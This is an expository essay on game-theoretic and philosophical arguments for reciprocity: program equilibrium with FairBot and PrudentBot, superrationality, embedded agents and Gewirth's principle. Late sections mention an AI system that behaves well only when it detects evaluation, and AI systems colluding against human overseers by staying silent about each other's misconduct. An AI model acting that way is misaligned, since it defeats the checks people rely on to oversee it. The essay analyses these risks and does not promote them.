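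The philosopher Peter Danielson sides with Gauthier in *Artificial Morality* and tests Gauthier's idea in software. He pits "moral robots" against amoral competitors in tournaments of games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and the moral players do better. They can test one another's principles before acting, which gives them the transparency that Gauthier's argument requires.

Danielson's conditional cooperator cooperates with any player that will cooperate with it, much as a constrained maximizer does. His reciprocal cooperator cooperates only when its own cooperation is needed to secure the partner's. The two behave alike toward defectors, toward their own kind and toward each other, but they differ when they meet a player that cooperates unconditionally. The conditional cooperator cooperates and gets 3, while the reciprocal cooperator defects, because it will receive cooperation anyway,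 and gets 5. If a fifth of the population cooperates unconditionally, the reciprocal cooperator gets an average of 0.4 more per encounter than the conditional cooperator.

This exploitation can also protect the wider population. Among conditional cooperators, unconditional cooperators get 3 from every encounter, so nothing stops them from multiplying. Once they are common, plain defectors can exploit them. Reciprocal cooperators keep unconditional cooperators rare by defecting against them, which leaves them with 0 from each of those encounters.

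Danielson titles one chapter of the book "A moral monster?", and the worry is fair. People who hope that reason leads to reciprocity usually want an agent that returns kindness. The best-scoring player here does so only when the other side would otherwise stop cooperating. On this argument, a rational agent should exploit a partner that cooperates unconditionally, because doing so won't end the partner's cooperation.

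Danielson's *Competition among cooperators* (2002) starts from a finding by the economists Sethi and Somanathan that many kinds of reciprocal preferences can survive evolutionary pressure. They conjectured that fewer would survive once reciprocal strategies had to compete with one another. In Danielson's evolutionary models, reciprocity was necessary for the best cooperative outcomes but not sufficient. Knowing that an agent reciprocates is therefore not enough to predict how well it and its partners will do.

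### Programs that receive each other's code

Software lets us replace Gauthier's loose notion of a visible disposition with an exact one. Suppose two people each submit a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma for them, and each program receives the other's source code before it acts. The economist Ken Binmore considered such an exchange of code in the 1980s, though he still thought cooperation irrational. McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 each described a program that achieves cooperation. Tennenholtz rediscovered the idea in 2004 and called the result a program equilibrium, a pair of programs where neither person could do better by submitting a different one.

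The simplest such program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot. If both people submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If one switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects against it, and the switcher gets at most 1. So mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in a game played once.

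The problem of the second mover disappears here. A program that has received cooperation cannot reconsider, because its author made the only choice when submitting it. That choice is also rational under causal decision theory, since submitting a different program would cause the other program to act differently. However, the author now does the reasoning instead of the agent. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that program equilibrium requires rational designers and does not address how the agent itself should reason. They would like a learning system to work out for itself that it can use such a program. Logical decision theory is one attempt to let the agent do this reasoning.

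CliqueBot is also fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, notes that two copies will defect against each other if a comment is added to one, even though the comment has no effect on how it runs. A population of CliqueBots would split into groups that defect against each other over differences in formatting. A list of approved programs would help a little, but somebody would have to judge each program in advance. A better program would examine what the other one does.

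### Why two FairBots cooperate

One method is to run the other program and copy its move. If both programs do this, each run starts another, and neither program finishes.

FairBot, the program that Barasz and colleagues study, instead looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. Its proofs use Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can be used to reason about programs and proofs because we can encode both as numbers. As long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements about what these programs do, no program can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only when it has proved that the other program will too.

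FairBot's behavior against another FairBot is much less obvious. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with the code. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows which one occurs.

Here □X means "there is a proof of X". By Löb's theorem, if the axioms prove □X → X ("if X has a proof, then X is true"), they also prove X itself. Consistent axioms therefore cannot prove □X → X for every X, which is surprising because the implication sounds as though it should always hold. For example, when X is the false statement 0 = 1, proving □X → X amounts to proving that 0 = 1 has no proof, and so that the axioms are consistent. Gödel had already shown that consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency.

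For two FairBots, possibly written in different ways, the argument runs as follows.

1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.
2. The second FairBot cooperates if A has a proof, so □A → B. The first cooperates if B has a proof, so □B → A. Both facts follow from the code, and Peano Arithmetic can prove them.
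3. A proof of "A and B" supplies a proof of A and a proof of B. By step 2, B and A are then both true. So Peano Arithmetic proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic therefore proves "A and B".
5. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

Step 4 is the strange part, so here is why the theorem holds. Suppose the axioms prove □X → X. We can use the same kind of self-reference as Gödel to construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then X". Suppose L has a proof. Then there is a proof of "if L has a proof, then X". There is also a proof that L has a proof, because checking a proof is a mechanical task that arithmetic can describe. Together these give a proof of X. This reasoning can be carried out within the axioms, so they prove □L → □X. Combined with □X → X, that gives □L → X, which is equivalent to L. The axioms therefore prove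 L, so they also prove □L, and X follows from □L and □L → X.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other because cooperation is the move that requires a proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies the mirror image of FairBot, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. When two of these programs meet, the same argument with the moves swapped shows that both defect and get 1, even though the program sounds more generous than FairBot.

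Duclaux and colleagues also solved the open problem of what happens when FairBot meets its mirror image. If we swap "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any proof about these programs, we get another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. Since no opponent can exploit FairBot, FairBot must be the one that defects, and it gets 5 while the more trusting program gets 0.

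### Limited proof searches

The FairBot described so far may search forever. A real program has to stop, for instance after checking every proof up to some length *k*. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for such limited searches, which implies that two FairBots still cooperate if *k* is large enough.

Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in that proof in 2026 while checking a list of open problems. Critch corrected the theorem's assumptions, and Duclaux and colleagues have since proved a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step. So the cooperation result is secure. How large *k* has to be is still an open problem, and Levine notes that a good bound would show how much computation the agents need to cooperate, as well as that cooperation is possible.

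Duclaux and colleagues describe the search as finite but computationally impractical, and they worked out what their programs do by proving theorems about them instead of running them. Large neural networks pose a further problem, because proving anything about the output of a program that nobody can interpret may be difficult or impossible, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024).

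### What PrudentBot adds

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because it can easily prove that the program will cooperate. It therefore gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues treat this as a flaw and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes both tests, so PrudentBot cooperates with it. The table gives the payoff to the program on the left.

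| | Always cooperates | Always defects | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Always defects** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second proof needs slightly stronger axioms than the first. FairBot defects against a constant defector because it finds no proof of cooperation. To prove that it will find none, we must assume that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, which Peano Arithmetic cannot prove. PrudentBot therefore adds that assumption as an axiom when it searches for the second proof.

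Some test of this kind is unavoidable. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a program of this family looks only at what the other program does to it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, then it must also cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. Such a program can establish only that its opponent will cooperate, which is true of both FairBot and the unconditional cooperator. To tell them apart, it has to check how the opponent treats a third program.

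PrudentBot is a close relative of Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, and it raises the same moral question of whether it is acceptable to exploit an unconditional cooperator. Barasz and colleagues answer with a humorous example. You have a cold and are deciding whether to stay at home. The virus could have mutated into something that put you in hospital, with a small chance of causing a full outbreak, but it predictably hasn't. Formally, you are in a prisoner's dilemma with an unconditional cooperator, yet nobody concludes that they should repay the virus by going out and infecting their friends. Their point is that many things "cooperate" without responding to how we treat them, and we owe most of them nothing. That seems right about viruses, but it is less reassuring when a partner cooperates because it is trusting or has no alternative.

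No program, including PrudentBot, is the best possible one. For any program X, someone could write a program that cooperates with everyone except X. Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs it can prove would cooperate with a program that always defects. Every sensible program in the table does badly against TrollBot. The researchers think such opponents are unlikely to arise naturally, but could not turn that intuition into a definition of the best program. Repeated games also have no best possible strategy.

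### Running the other program with a chance of stopping

Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, describes a program that does not need proofs. It cooperates with a small probability ε, say 1 percent. Otherwise it runs the other program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the first runs the second, which runs another copy of the first, and so on. Each level has a 1 percent chance of ending the chain, so the chain ends after about 100 levels on average. The last program cooperates and each program above it copies the one below, so the first program cooperates too.

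A program that always defects gains very little against Oesterheld's program. It gets 5 in the 1 percent of cases where Oesterheld's program cooperates outright and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.04. It would have got 3 by cooperating.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, since both cooperate at the start and then copy what the partner did "last time". Suppose a partner shifts slightly from cooperating towards defecting. It gains T − R = 2 per unit of probability shifted. But Oesterheld's program copies the shift with probability 1 − ε, and the partner loses R − S = 3 for each unit of cooperation withdrawn. The partner gains nothing by defecting if 3(1 − ε) ≥ 2, so the chance of running the other program must be at least 2/3. The continuation weight δ had to reach the same threshold for tit for tat. The chain of simulations takes the place of future rounds, and Oesterheld shows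 that other strategies for repeated games can also be turned into programs for a single encounter.

This method also eases the worry about hostile camps. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld shows that the proof-based and randomised versions of FairBot cooperate with each other, so two designers can choose quite different methods and their programs can still cooperate.

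Simulation becomes harder with more players. In a three-player game, a program may need to run both other programs, and each of those would run two more. With ε at 1 percent, each program starts 1.98 new ones on average, so the number of simulations tends to grow and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues say this is why Oesterheld's program doesn't work well beyond two players.

### The cost of the premise

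All these results replace the expectation of future contact with three assumptions about code: the other program can analyse it, it is the code that will run, and nobody can change it afterwards. Barasz and colleagues ask whether their theorems imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, and answer "no, not yet". Their main reasons are that a perfectly reliable exchange of code is artificial and that the computations may take intractably long.

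Duclaux and colleagues show that cooperation between such programs depends on honesty. If each player can replace its program with one that looks identical to the other side but makes any move the player likes, cooperation is not an equilibrium. In any pair of programs that cooperate, one player can swap in a lookalike that defects. The other program can't detect the change and still cooperates, so the first player gets 5 instead of 3. The only equilibrium outcome left is mutual defection, as in the ordinary one-shot game.

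Testing a program without reading its code leaves the same loophole, because the program can behave well on every input its partner might test and differently on others. Duclaux and colleagues point out that an AI system poses this problem if it can tell when it is being evaluated. Whether humans could read an AI system well enough to close the loophole is a separate question.

Under partial transparency, cooperation depends on how much each program learns about the other. Duclaux and colleagues tested eight programs with slightly different payoffs (3, 2, 0 and −1). Each program received only a probability distribution over which of the eight it was facing. It cooperated if the distribution assigned enough probability to opponents it would cooperate with if it knew their identity. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent that this information removed.

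Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. When programs required 80 percent confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium existed at 0.48. When they required only 50 percent, the threshold was 0.14 if the information concerned the programs' behaviour and 0.07 if it concerned their code. When they required certainty, only full transparency was enough. These thresholds would change with a different set of programs, but the pattern fits Gauthier's condition that constraint is advantageous only when recognition is good enough.

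Commitment matters as much as honesty. If a program could rewrite itself after the other had read it, it would be in the position of MacIntosh's second mover, whose partner has already committed to cooperating and who can get 5 points by defecting. A human institution or a piece of hardware might prevent the rewrite, but then part of the reason for cooperating lies outside the agent.

Transparency between AI systems also has a drawback for anyone who hopes reciprocity will make these systems safe. Some oversight schemes rely on AI systems to challenge or report one another. Duclaux and colleagues model such a scheme as a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperation" means that two systems stay silent about each other's misconduct. In this model, anything that helps the systems cooperate, including transparency, also helps them collude against their human overseers.

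Even full transparency permits reciprocity but does not guarantee it. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium at every level of transparency, because neither would gain by cooperating with a program that defects regardless of the other's code. In the eight-program experiment with full transparency, Duclaux and colleagues found some equilibria in which both players always cooperated, some in which both always defected, and one in which both cooperated 11 times out of 18. When they simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread, every run ended in full cooperation. This result is encouraging, but it comes from selection among eight programs written by people, and a single agent choosing its program cannot infer from it what a stranger will submit.

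Some of the equilibria are also very unequal. As Cooper and colleagues report, a program equilibrium can produce any feasible payoffs that give each player more than it could guarantee itself, which here is 1. Suppose the first player's program cooperates with probability one half if the other program always cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. The second player's program always cooperates with a program that follows this rule and defects against any other. The first player then averages 4 and the second 1.5. Neither can gain by switching programs, because the other's program would then defect, leaving the player who switched with at most 1.

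## The argument from agents that reason alike

Programs that read each other's code can cooperate in a single encounter, but only if each can see the code the other will actually run and that code does not change. The argument from agents that reason alike does not require access to code. If two agents know they reason in the same way, each can predict the other's choice by working out its own.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter named this idea superrationality in a 1983 column for *Scientific American* (reprinted in Hofstadter 1985). He had written to twenty friends and asked each to answer C (cooperate) or D (defect) without conferring. He paired each answer with each of the other nineteen, with payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0. Each friend would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

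Hofstadter argues by analogy with arithmetic. Two children who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. Likewise, if reasoning alone settles the friends' problem, everyone who reasons correctly will reach the same answer. Rational players will therefore all choose C or all choose D. Each gets $57 if all choose C and $19 if all choose D, so Hofstadter concludes that they will choose C.

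If two players who reason identically must make the same choice, the only possible payoffs are 3 each for cooperating and 1 each for defecting. The usual argument for defection compares 5 with 3 and 1 with 0, but the payoffs of 5 and 0 arise only when the players choose differently.

The players must be rational, and each must also count on the others to be rational, to count on everyone else in the same way, and so on. *Superrational types* (2018) states the resulting rule in two steps: the players consider only the outcomes in which they all use the same strategy, then pick the one that gives each of them the highest payoff. The strategy may be random. If two players both cooperate with probability *p*, each has an expected payoff of 3*p*² + 5*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + 3*p* − *p*². This increases until *p* = 1, so both should cooperate with certainty.

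In some games, agents that reason alike should randomise. Hofstadter imagines twenty people who may each send a telegram, and a sender wins a prize only if no one else sends one. The best rule for all of them to follow is to send with probability 1/20, which gives each player a chance of winning just under 2 percent. A player who rolls a die to decide and gets "don't send" will be tempted to send anyway. Hofstadter replies that anyone who gives in never really decided to follow the die.

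Of the twenty friends, fourteen defected and six cooperated. The defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Some cooperators had other motives, such as not wanting to appear in the magazine as a defector. One friend, Scott Buresh, came close to Hofstadter's reasoning. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and concluded that about a third of the others would cooperate. He then defected because that paid better against such a group, but he didn't revise his prediction to account for this final decision.

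### How alike the agents must be

Real agents are rarely certain to match. Suppose an agent thinks its partner will make the same choice as it does with probability *m*, whichever choice that is, and treats its own choice as evidence of the partner's. If it cooperates, it expects 3*m*. If it defects, it expects *m* + 5(1 − *m*) = 5 − 4*m*. Cooperation is better when

3*m* > 5 − 4*m*, or *m* > 5/7.

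So the agent needs to be about 71 percent confident of a match for cooperating to be worth more than defecting. At *m* = 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4, but at *m* = 0.6, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6.

Whether the agent should cooperate depends on how much its choice changes the forecast of its partner's choice, so *m* should not be read as a measure of how often people agree. In a population where 90 percent defect regardless, a defector will match its partner 90 percent of the time, but an agent that switched to cooperating would usually be exploited. If the partner cooperates with probability *a* when the agent cooperates and *b* when it defects, the agent should cooperate when 3*a* > 1 + 4*b*, which never holds if *a* and *b* are equal.

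A commenter in the forum thread *Hofstadter's Superrationality* makes a related point about Hofstadter's game. Some of the other players reason as you do and some don't, so you are in effect choosing for the first group only. We can put numbers on this. Let *f* be the chance that the partner reasons exactly as the agent does, and *c* the chance that any other kind of partner cooperates. Cooperation is better when

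3*f* > 1 + (1 − *f*)*c*.

If all the others defect, *f* must exceed 1/3 for the agent to cooperate. If half of them cooperate, it must exceed 3/7. This is equivalent to the 5/7 threshold, because an unrelated partner will then match the agent's choice half the time. If all of them cooperate, *f* must exceed 1/2. The required *f* rises as more of the others cooperate because the agent gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector.

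In large groups, much weaker links between agents' decisions can be enough to justify cooperation. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes a version of Hofstadter's game in which each of twenty players either adds $2 to everyone else's payoff or takes $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects. An agent should cooperate if doing so raises the number of other cooperators it expects by more than 2.5 out of 19, which is an average increase of about 13 percentage points in each other player's probability of cooperating.

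### Whether a choice counts as evidence

The argument assumes that an agent may treat its own choice as evidence of its partner's. Causal decision theory doesn't allow this. Under that theory, the partner's choice is fixed, so the agent uses the same probability *x* that its partner cooperates whichever act it considers. Cooperating is then worth 3*x* and defecting 1 + 4*x*, so defecting is always better by 1 + *x*, even against an exact copy.

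A causal decision theorist can accept that all rational players will give the same answer. On this view they will all give D, and it is unfortunate that each would have been richer if rational players gave C. Hofstadter's arithmetic analogy therefore supports the claim that the players will give the same answer, but not that each should choose as though choosing for everyone.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent's similarity to its partner can give it a reason to cooperate. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected value, calculated using probabilities conditional on that act. Its own cooperation would be evidence that a similar partner will also cooperate.

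The standard objection is that an act can be evidence of a good outcome without helping to cause it. Suppose a gene causes both a taste for coffee and heart disease, while coffee itself is harmless. Declining a cup might be a sign that you lack the gene, but it won't remove the gene if you have it. Causal decision theorists think an agent that cooperates with its copy makes the same mistake as someone who declines coffee to avoid heart disease, because its choice is evidence of what the copy will do but doesn't affect it.

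Logical decision theory offers a way to separate the two cases. The agent should cooperate with a copy because the copy runs the agent's decision procedure, but it can drink the coffee because the gene doesn't run that procedure. Applying the theory is difficult because it requires saying what would have happened if a fixed procedure had given a different output, which means supposing that a mathematical fact were false. There is no agreed mathematical account of such suppositions.

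The same dispute arises in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. You can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that holds a small prize. A reliable predictor has put a large prize in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Fourny (2017) connects taking both boxes with the reasoning behind Nash equilibrium, where each choice is independent of what has already happened. It connects taking one box with the alternative reasoning that superrationality needs.

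Evidential and logical decision theories can recommend different actions once the agent learns what its partner did. Hofstadter says you should cooperate even if the others' answers are lying on the table in sealed envelopes. But if you open one and find a C, your choice is no longer evidence about that answer, so evidential decision theory recommends defecting and taking 5. An agent following logical decision theory may still cooperate, if the partner cooperated because it predicted how the agent's procedure would respond. In that case, an agent disposed to return cooperation gets 3 instead of the 1 it would get without that disposition. Gauthier's constrained maximizer is in the same position after its partner has moved, and of these three theories only the logical one recommends cooperating in return.

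### Agents that predict themselves

The informal argument doesn't explain where an agent's beliefs about its similarity to others would come from. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) offers an answer that builds on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight and plans accordingly.

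AIXI treats itself as separate from the world. Its hypotheses describe the environment, and it updates their probabilities only on its observations. An embedded agent's hypotheses describe whole "universes" that include both the environment and the agent's way of acting. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and learns from both.

When an embedded agent considers cooperating, it conditions on doing so, which shifts probability towards universes in which an agent like itself cooperates. If many of those universes also contain similar agents, it will expect more cooperation from others. Within each universe, no player's move causes another's in the same round, and the change in expectation comes entirely from the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in.

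Meulemans and colleagues work through an example in which two identical agents play repeatedly but care only about the current round, so that fear of retaliation has no influence. Each starts with some probability α that the other is an exact copy. Otherwise it treats the other's policy as an independent draw from a wide range of policies, and *d* is the probability that such a policy would keep defecting against a constant defector. If α is small, both defect at first. But their moves always match, and each match makes it more likely that they are copies. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, both eventually switch to permanent cooperation if α > *d*/(1 + *d*). With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same reasoning gives

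α > *d*/(2 + *d*).

If *d* is 10 percent, α must exceed 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. An agent that starts out 5 percent confident that it faces a copy grows more confident until it passes 1/3 and cooperates. An agent that starts at 4 percent never gets beyond about 29 percent, so it defects forever. Two identical agents can therefore fail to ever cooperate because each initially thought it too unlikely that the other was a copy.

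### A different kind of equilibrium

The test for a Nash equilibrium changes one player's strategy and holds the others fixed. This makes little sense for two copies of the same agent, because changing one would change both. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define an *embedded equilibrium*, in which each player's policy is its best option given a shared account of how the players' policies are related. In a *subjective* embedded equilibrium, each player relies instead on its own beliefs, which must be consistent with what actually happens.

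Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma can be an equilibrium in both senses. Suppose each agent assigns probability 1 − ε to both cooperating and ε to both defecting. However small ε is, each agent is certain that if it defects, its partner will too. It therefore compares a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. Its partner does the same, so what they observe fits what they believed.

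No Nash equilibrium allows this behaviour. A correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal tells the players what to do, does not allow it either, because a player who ignores the signal still assumes that the others will follow it. An ordinary agent could behave this way only if it falsely believed that its own move *causes* its partner's.

However, mutual defection remains an equilibrium, and the subjective version permits far too much. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in their most general setting, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. For example, an agent may believe that departing from its current policy would be a sign that it lives in a terrible universe. It then never departs, so it never finds out that it was wrong.

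The equilibrium the agents reach therefore depends heavily on their prior beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues favour a Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to universes that can be described by shorter programs. A universe with two identical agents needs only one description of an agent, so it takes roughly half as much code as a universe with two different agents of similar complexity, and the prior gives it more weight. They prove that under any such prior, an agent's policy carries some information about its environment.

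This result is weaker than the argument for reciprocity needs. It shows that some pairs of agents and environments are closely linked under this prior, but not that an agent meeting a particular stranger will give enough weight to their similarity.

The framework also requires each agent to give some probability to the true universe, which contains the agent itself and others predicting it. To make this possible, Meulemans and colleagues give their agents access to an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no computer can. All the agents must consult the same oracle, so some of their agreement is built in. The ideal agents are incomputable, and any practical version would probably violate the requirement to give the true universe some probability. It is not known how well the results would hold for such approximations.

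The agents follow a form of evidential decision theory because Meulemans and colleagues chose it for them. They give two reasons: it allows forms of cooperation that causal decision theory rules out, and current AI models estimate conditional probabilities but do not easily represent interventions from outside. They also argue that an agent inside the world it models isn't intervening from outside, so ignoring what its choices reveal would make its predictions worse. A causal decision theorist could agree about the predictions and still deny that they should guide the choice.

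### Whether this is reciprocity

Superrational agents respond to how a partner reasons, and reciprocal agents to how it acts. The two can differ sharply.

If a partner cooperates while the embedded agent in the example above is still defecting, the agent learns that the partner can't be a copy, since a copy would have defected. It then treats the partner's choices as unrelated to its own and defects in every later round, whereas a tit-for-tat player would cooperate in the next round. In this model, the partner's past conduct matters only as evidence of what kind of reasoner it is.

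The argument also gives an agent no reason to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, or with anyone else whose choice is unconnected to its own. PrudentBot likewise defects against unconditional cooperators.

In other cases, superrationality requires more than reciprocity does. Oesterheld's paper concerns agents in distant parts of a very large universe who can never interact. An agent who cares only about reducing suffering, and lives where little remains, might have to choose between reducing it by one more unit and doing 100 units of good by the standards of agents elsewhere who value art or knowledge. If those agents face similar choices and reason similarly, the first agent's decision to promote their values is evidence that they will promote its values too.

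Oesterheld says that superrational cooperation "requires no reciprocity". An agent should help some who could never help it, because its choice is also evidence about whether others, whom it cannot help, will help it. Help may pass around a circle of agents, with none of them helping the one that helped it. But Oesterheld thinks superrationality has few implications for dealings on Earth, where we usually have better evidence about what others will do than our own choices provide. Ordinary cooperation, in which one side's conduct affects the other's, also seems more important there.

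Reasoning alike also does not determine how agents should divide unequal gains. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) notes that agents in different positions may disagree about who should get most of the benefit, which turns a simple decision into a negotiation. Oesterheld proposes that all the cooperators maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's goals, with the weights set so that each gains equally. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) extends superrational thinking to games in which the players' positions differ. The players still need to settle on the same method of dividing the gains, and the original argument does not specify one.

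### Doubts about similarity

Reasoning did not lead all of Hofstadter's friends to the same answer. Of the 190 possible pairs among them, 106 (56 percent) gave the same answer. Barasz and colleagues call it controversial, "to say the least", that agents' knowledge of their similar mental abilities is enough to justify cooperation.

One reply in the forum thread is that your own choice is most informative when you have little other evidence. Someone who comes up with superrationality independently learns something about what similar people may come up with, while someone who has read surveys of how people answer learns much less from their own decision. This strengthens the case for cooperating among strangers, but it also means the case can weaken as an agent gathers data.

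This argument may apply better to AI systems than to people. Meulemans and colleagues point out that many agents will be built on the same underlying model, and that separately built agents may arrive at similar solutions to similar problems. Two instances of one model with the same instructions could plausibly pass the 5/7 threshold, but a human and an AI system are much less likely to.

Greater intelligence does not remove the problem. Hofstadter describes a game, devised by the mathematician Bob Wolf, in which twenty people each have a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back has a higher expected payoff than pushing only if there is more than a 10 percent chance that the other nineteen all hold back. If they decide independently, each must have about an 89 percent chance of holding back.

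Suppose you suspect that one person might waver. That makes you waver slightly, and if you are typical, everyone else is wavering too, which gives you a much stronger reason to push the button. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt" and observes that clever players go through the steps faster. When agents reason alike, distrust can therefore spread among them as easily as trust.

### Disagreement about decision theory

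Two agents may be equally intelligent and still follow different decision theories. An evidential reasoner that knows its partner follows causal decision theory should expect the partner to defect regardless, so it should defect too. Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem for more than half a century without agreeing, which is at least some evidence that intelligence alone doesn't settle which theory to follow.

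A partial reply is that an agent that follows causal decision theory would sometimes choose to modify itself to behave as if it followed another theory, as Oesterheld notes. Suppose it expects someone to copy it tomorrow and make the copies play each other. If it adopts a rule today of cooperating with its copies, that will *cause* both of them to cooperate, and each will get 3 instead of 1. But this gives it a reason to cooperate only with agents whose choices the modification can affect, not with a stranger who already happens to think the same way.

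Superrationality makes cooperation the best choice given certain beliefs, and only under some decision theories. Hofstadter wanted to show that reason requires cooperation, but that would take a further argument that every rational agent must reject causal decision theory.

### Imitating similarity

Defectors who only seem to think alike are as much of a problem for this argument as impostors were for Gauthier's constrained maximizers. Hofstadter answers the temptation to defect by saying that a truly similar partner would have the same idea, so both would defect and get 1. This answer works only if the partner really is similar.

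*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) examines when imitation fails. Two people each submit a policy whose only input is a number measuring how different the two policies are. Each policy cooperates if its number is at or below a threshold its owner chose. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. If both owners choose a threshold of 1, both policies always cooperate.

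Suppose one owner lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect a little more. Its policy now defects 20 percent of the time. But the two policies are also less alike, so the other one defects 10 percent of the time. In the paper's example, where defecting against a cooperator yields 4, the first owner's average falls from 3 to 2.9, and full cooperation is an equilibrium.

With a temptation payoff of 5, however, the average rises to 3.08, and cooperation breaks down. Defecting on a cooperator gains 2 points and losing the partner's cooperation costs 3, so the partner must withdraw at least two thirds as much cooperation as the agent does, the same ratio required for tit for tat. Under this measure, the partner withdraws only half as much.

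A good measure of similarity can deter imitation if an agent can't become less cooperative without looking noticeably different. Such measures also tend to avoid the lopsided equilibria that full transparency allows. Under certain conditions on the game and the measure, the best equilibrium gives both players equal payoffs. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and learning systems that started from random policies and repeatedly adapted to each other generally ended up there. They reached partial cooperation only after first being trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random policies.

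## The argument that agency itself commits an agent to reciprocity

The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that an agent must respect other agents even when it has nothing to gain by doing so. His argument, which uses no game theory, starts from the fact that an agent acts for purposes and concludes that an agent contradicts itself if it denies other agents the rights it claims for itself. The earlier arguments from repetition, code-reading and similarity give an agent a reason to cooperate only if it holds certain beliefs about its partner. If Gewirth is right, the agent needs no such beliefs, and reason requires it to follow a version of the Golden Rule.

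Gewirth called this version the principle of generic consistency. It requires an agent to respect the "generic rights" of everyone its actions affect, as well as its own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains that these are rights to freedom and well-being, which Gewirth calls generic because all successful action depends on them. Freedom means controlling one's own behaviour by unforced choice. Well-being covers life, health, and the wider abilities and resources that an agent needs to succeed. Under the principle, agents must not take freedom or well-being from each other. They must also help those who cannot secure them alone, unless helping would mean a comparable loss for themselves.

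Gewirth's principle differs from reciprocity as a strategy because what an agent owes others does not depend on what it gets back. PrudentBot exploits a partner that cooperates unconditionally, since that partner will cooperate anyway. Under Gewirth's principle, such a partner has the same rights as any other agent, and so does a stranger the agent will never meet again.

### The steps

Gewirth's argument is in the first person, and each agent is supposed to go through it for itself.

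1. I act for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good, in the minimal sense that I think it worth pursuing. A burglar regards a burglary as good in this sense.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all, so I must regard them as necessary goods.
4. I must therefore claim a right to them, which means holding that others ought not to interfere with them.
5. The ground of my claim is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
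6. Every other agent has the same ground, so I must accept that every agent has these rights.

Gewirth states the argument in the first person to get around David Hume's point that we cannot derive an "ought" from an "is". He argues that every rational agent must *hold* that all agents have rights, not that agents have rights because they have needs. Holding this would be enough to guide an AI system's behaviour if the system acted on what it held.

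Few philosophers have accepted the argument. Deryck Beyleveld, its leading defender, acknowledged in *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights* (2012) that philosophers had met it with "widespread scepticism".

### From needing freedom to having a right to it

The philosopher Donald Regan objects to step 3. Gewirth thinks an agent must value freedom broad enough to support many purposes it does not have, but Regan argues that it need not value anything nearly so broad. If so, an AI system with one narrow goal could value only the freedom that this goal requires. Different agents would then claim different things, and it would no longer follow that they all have the same rights.

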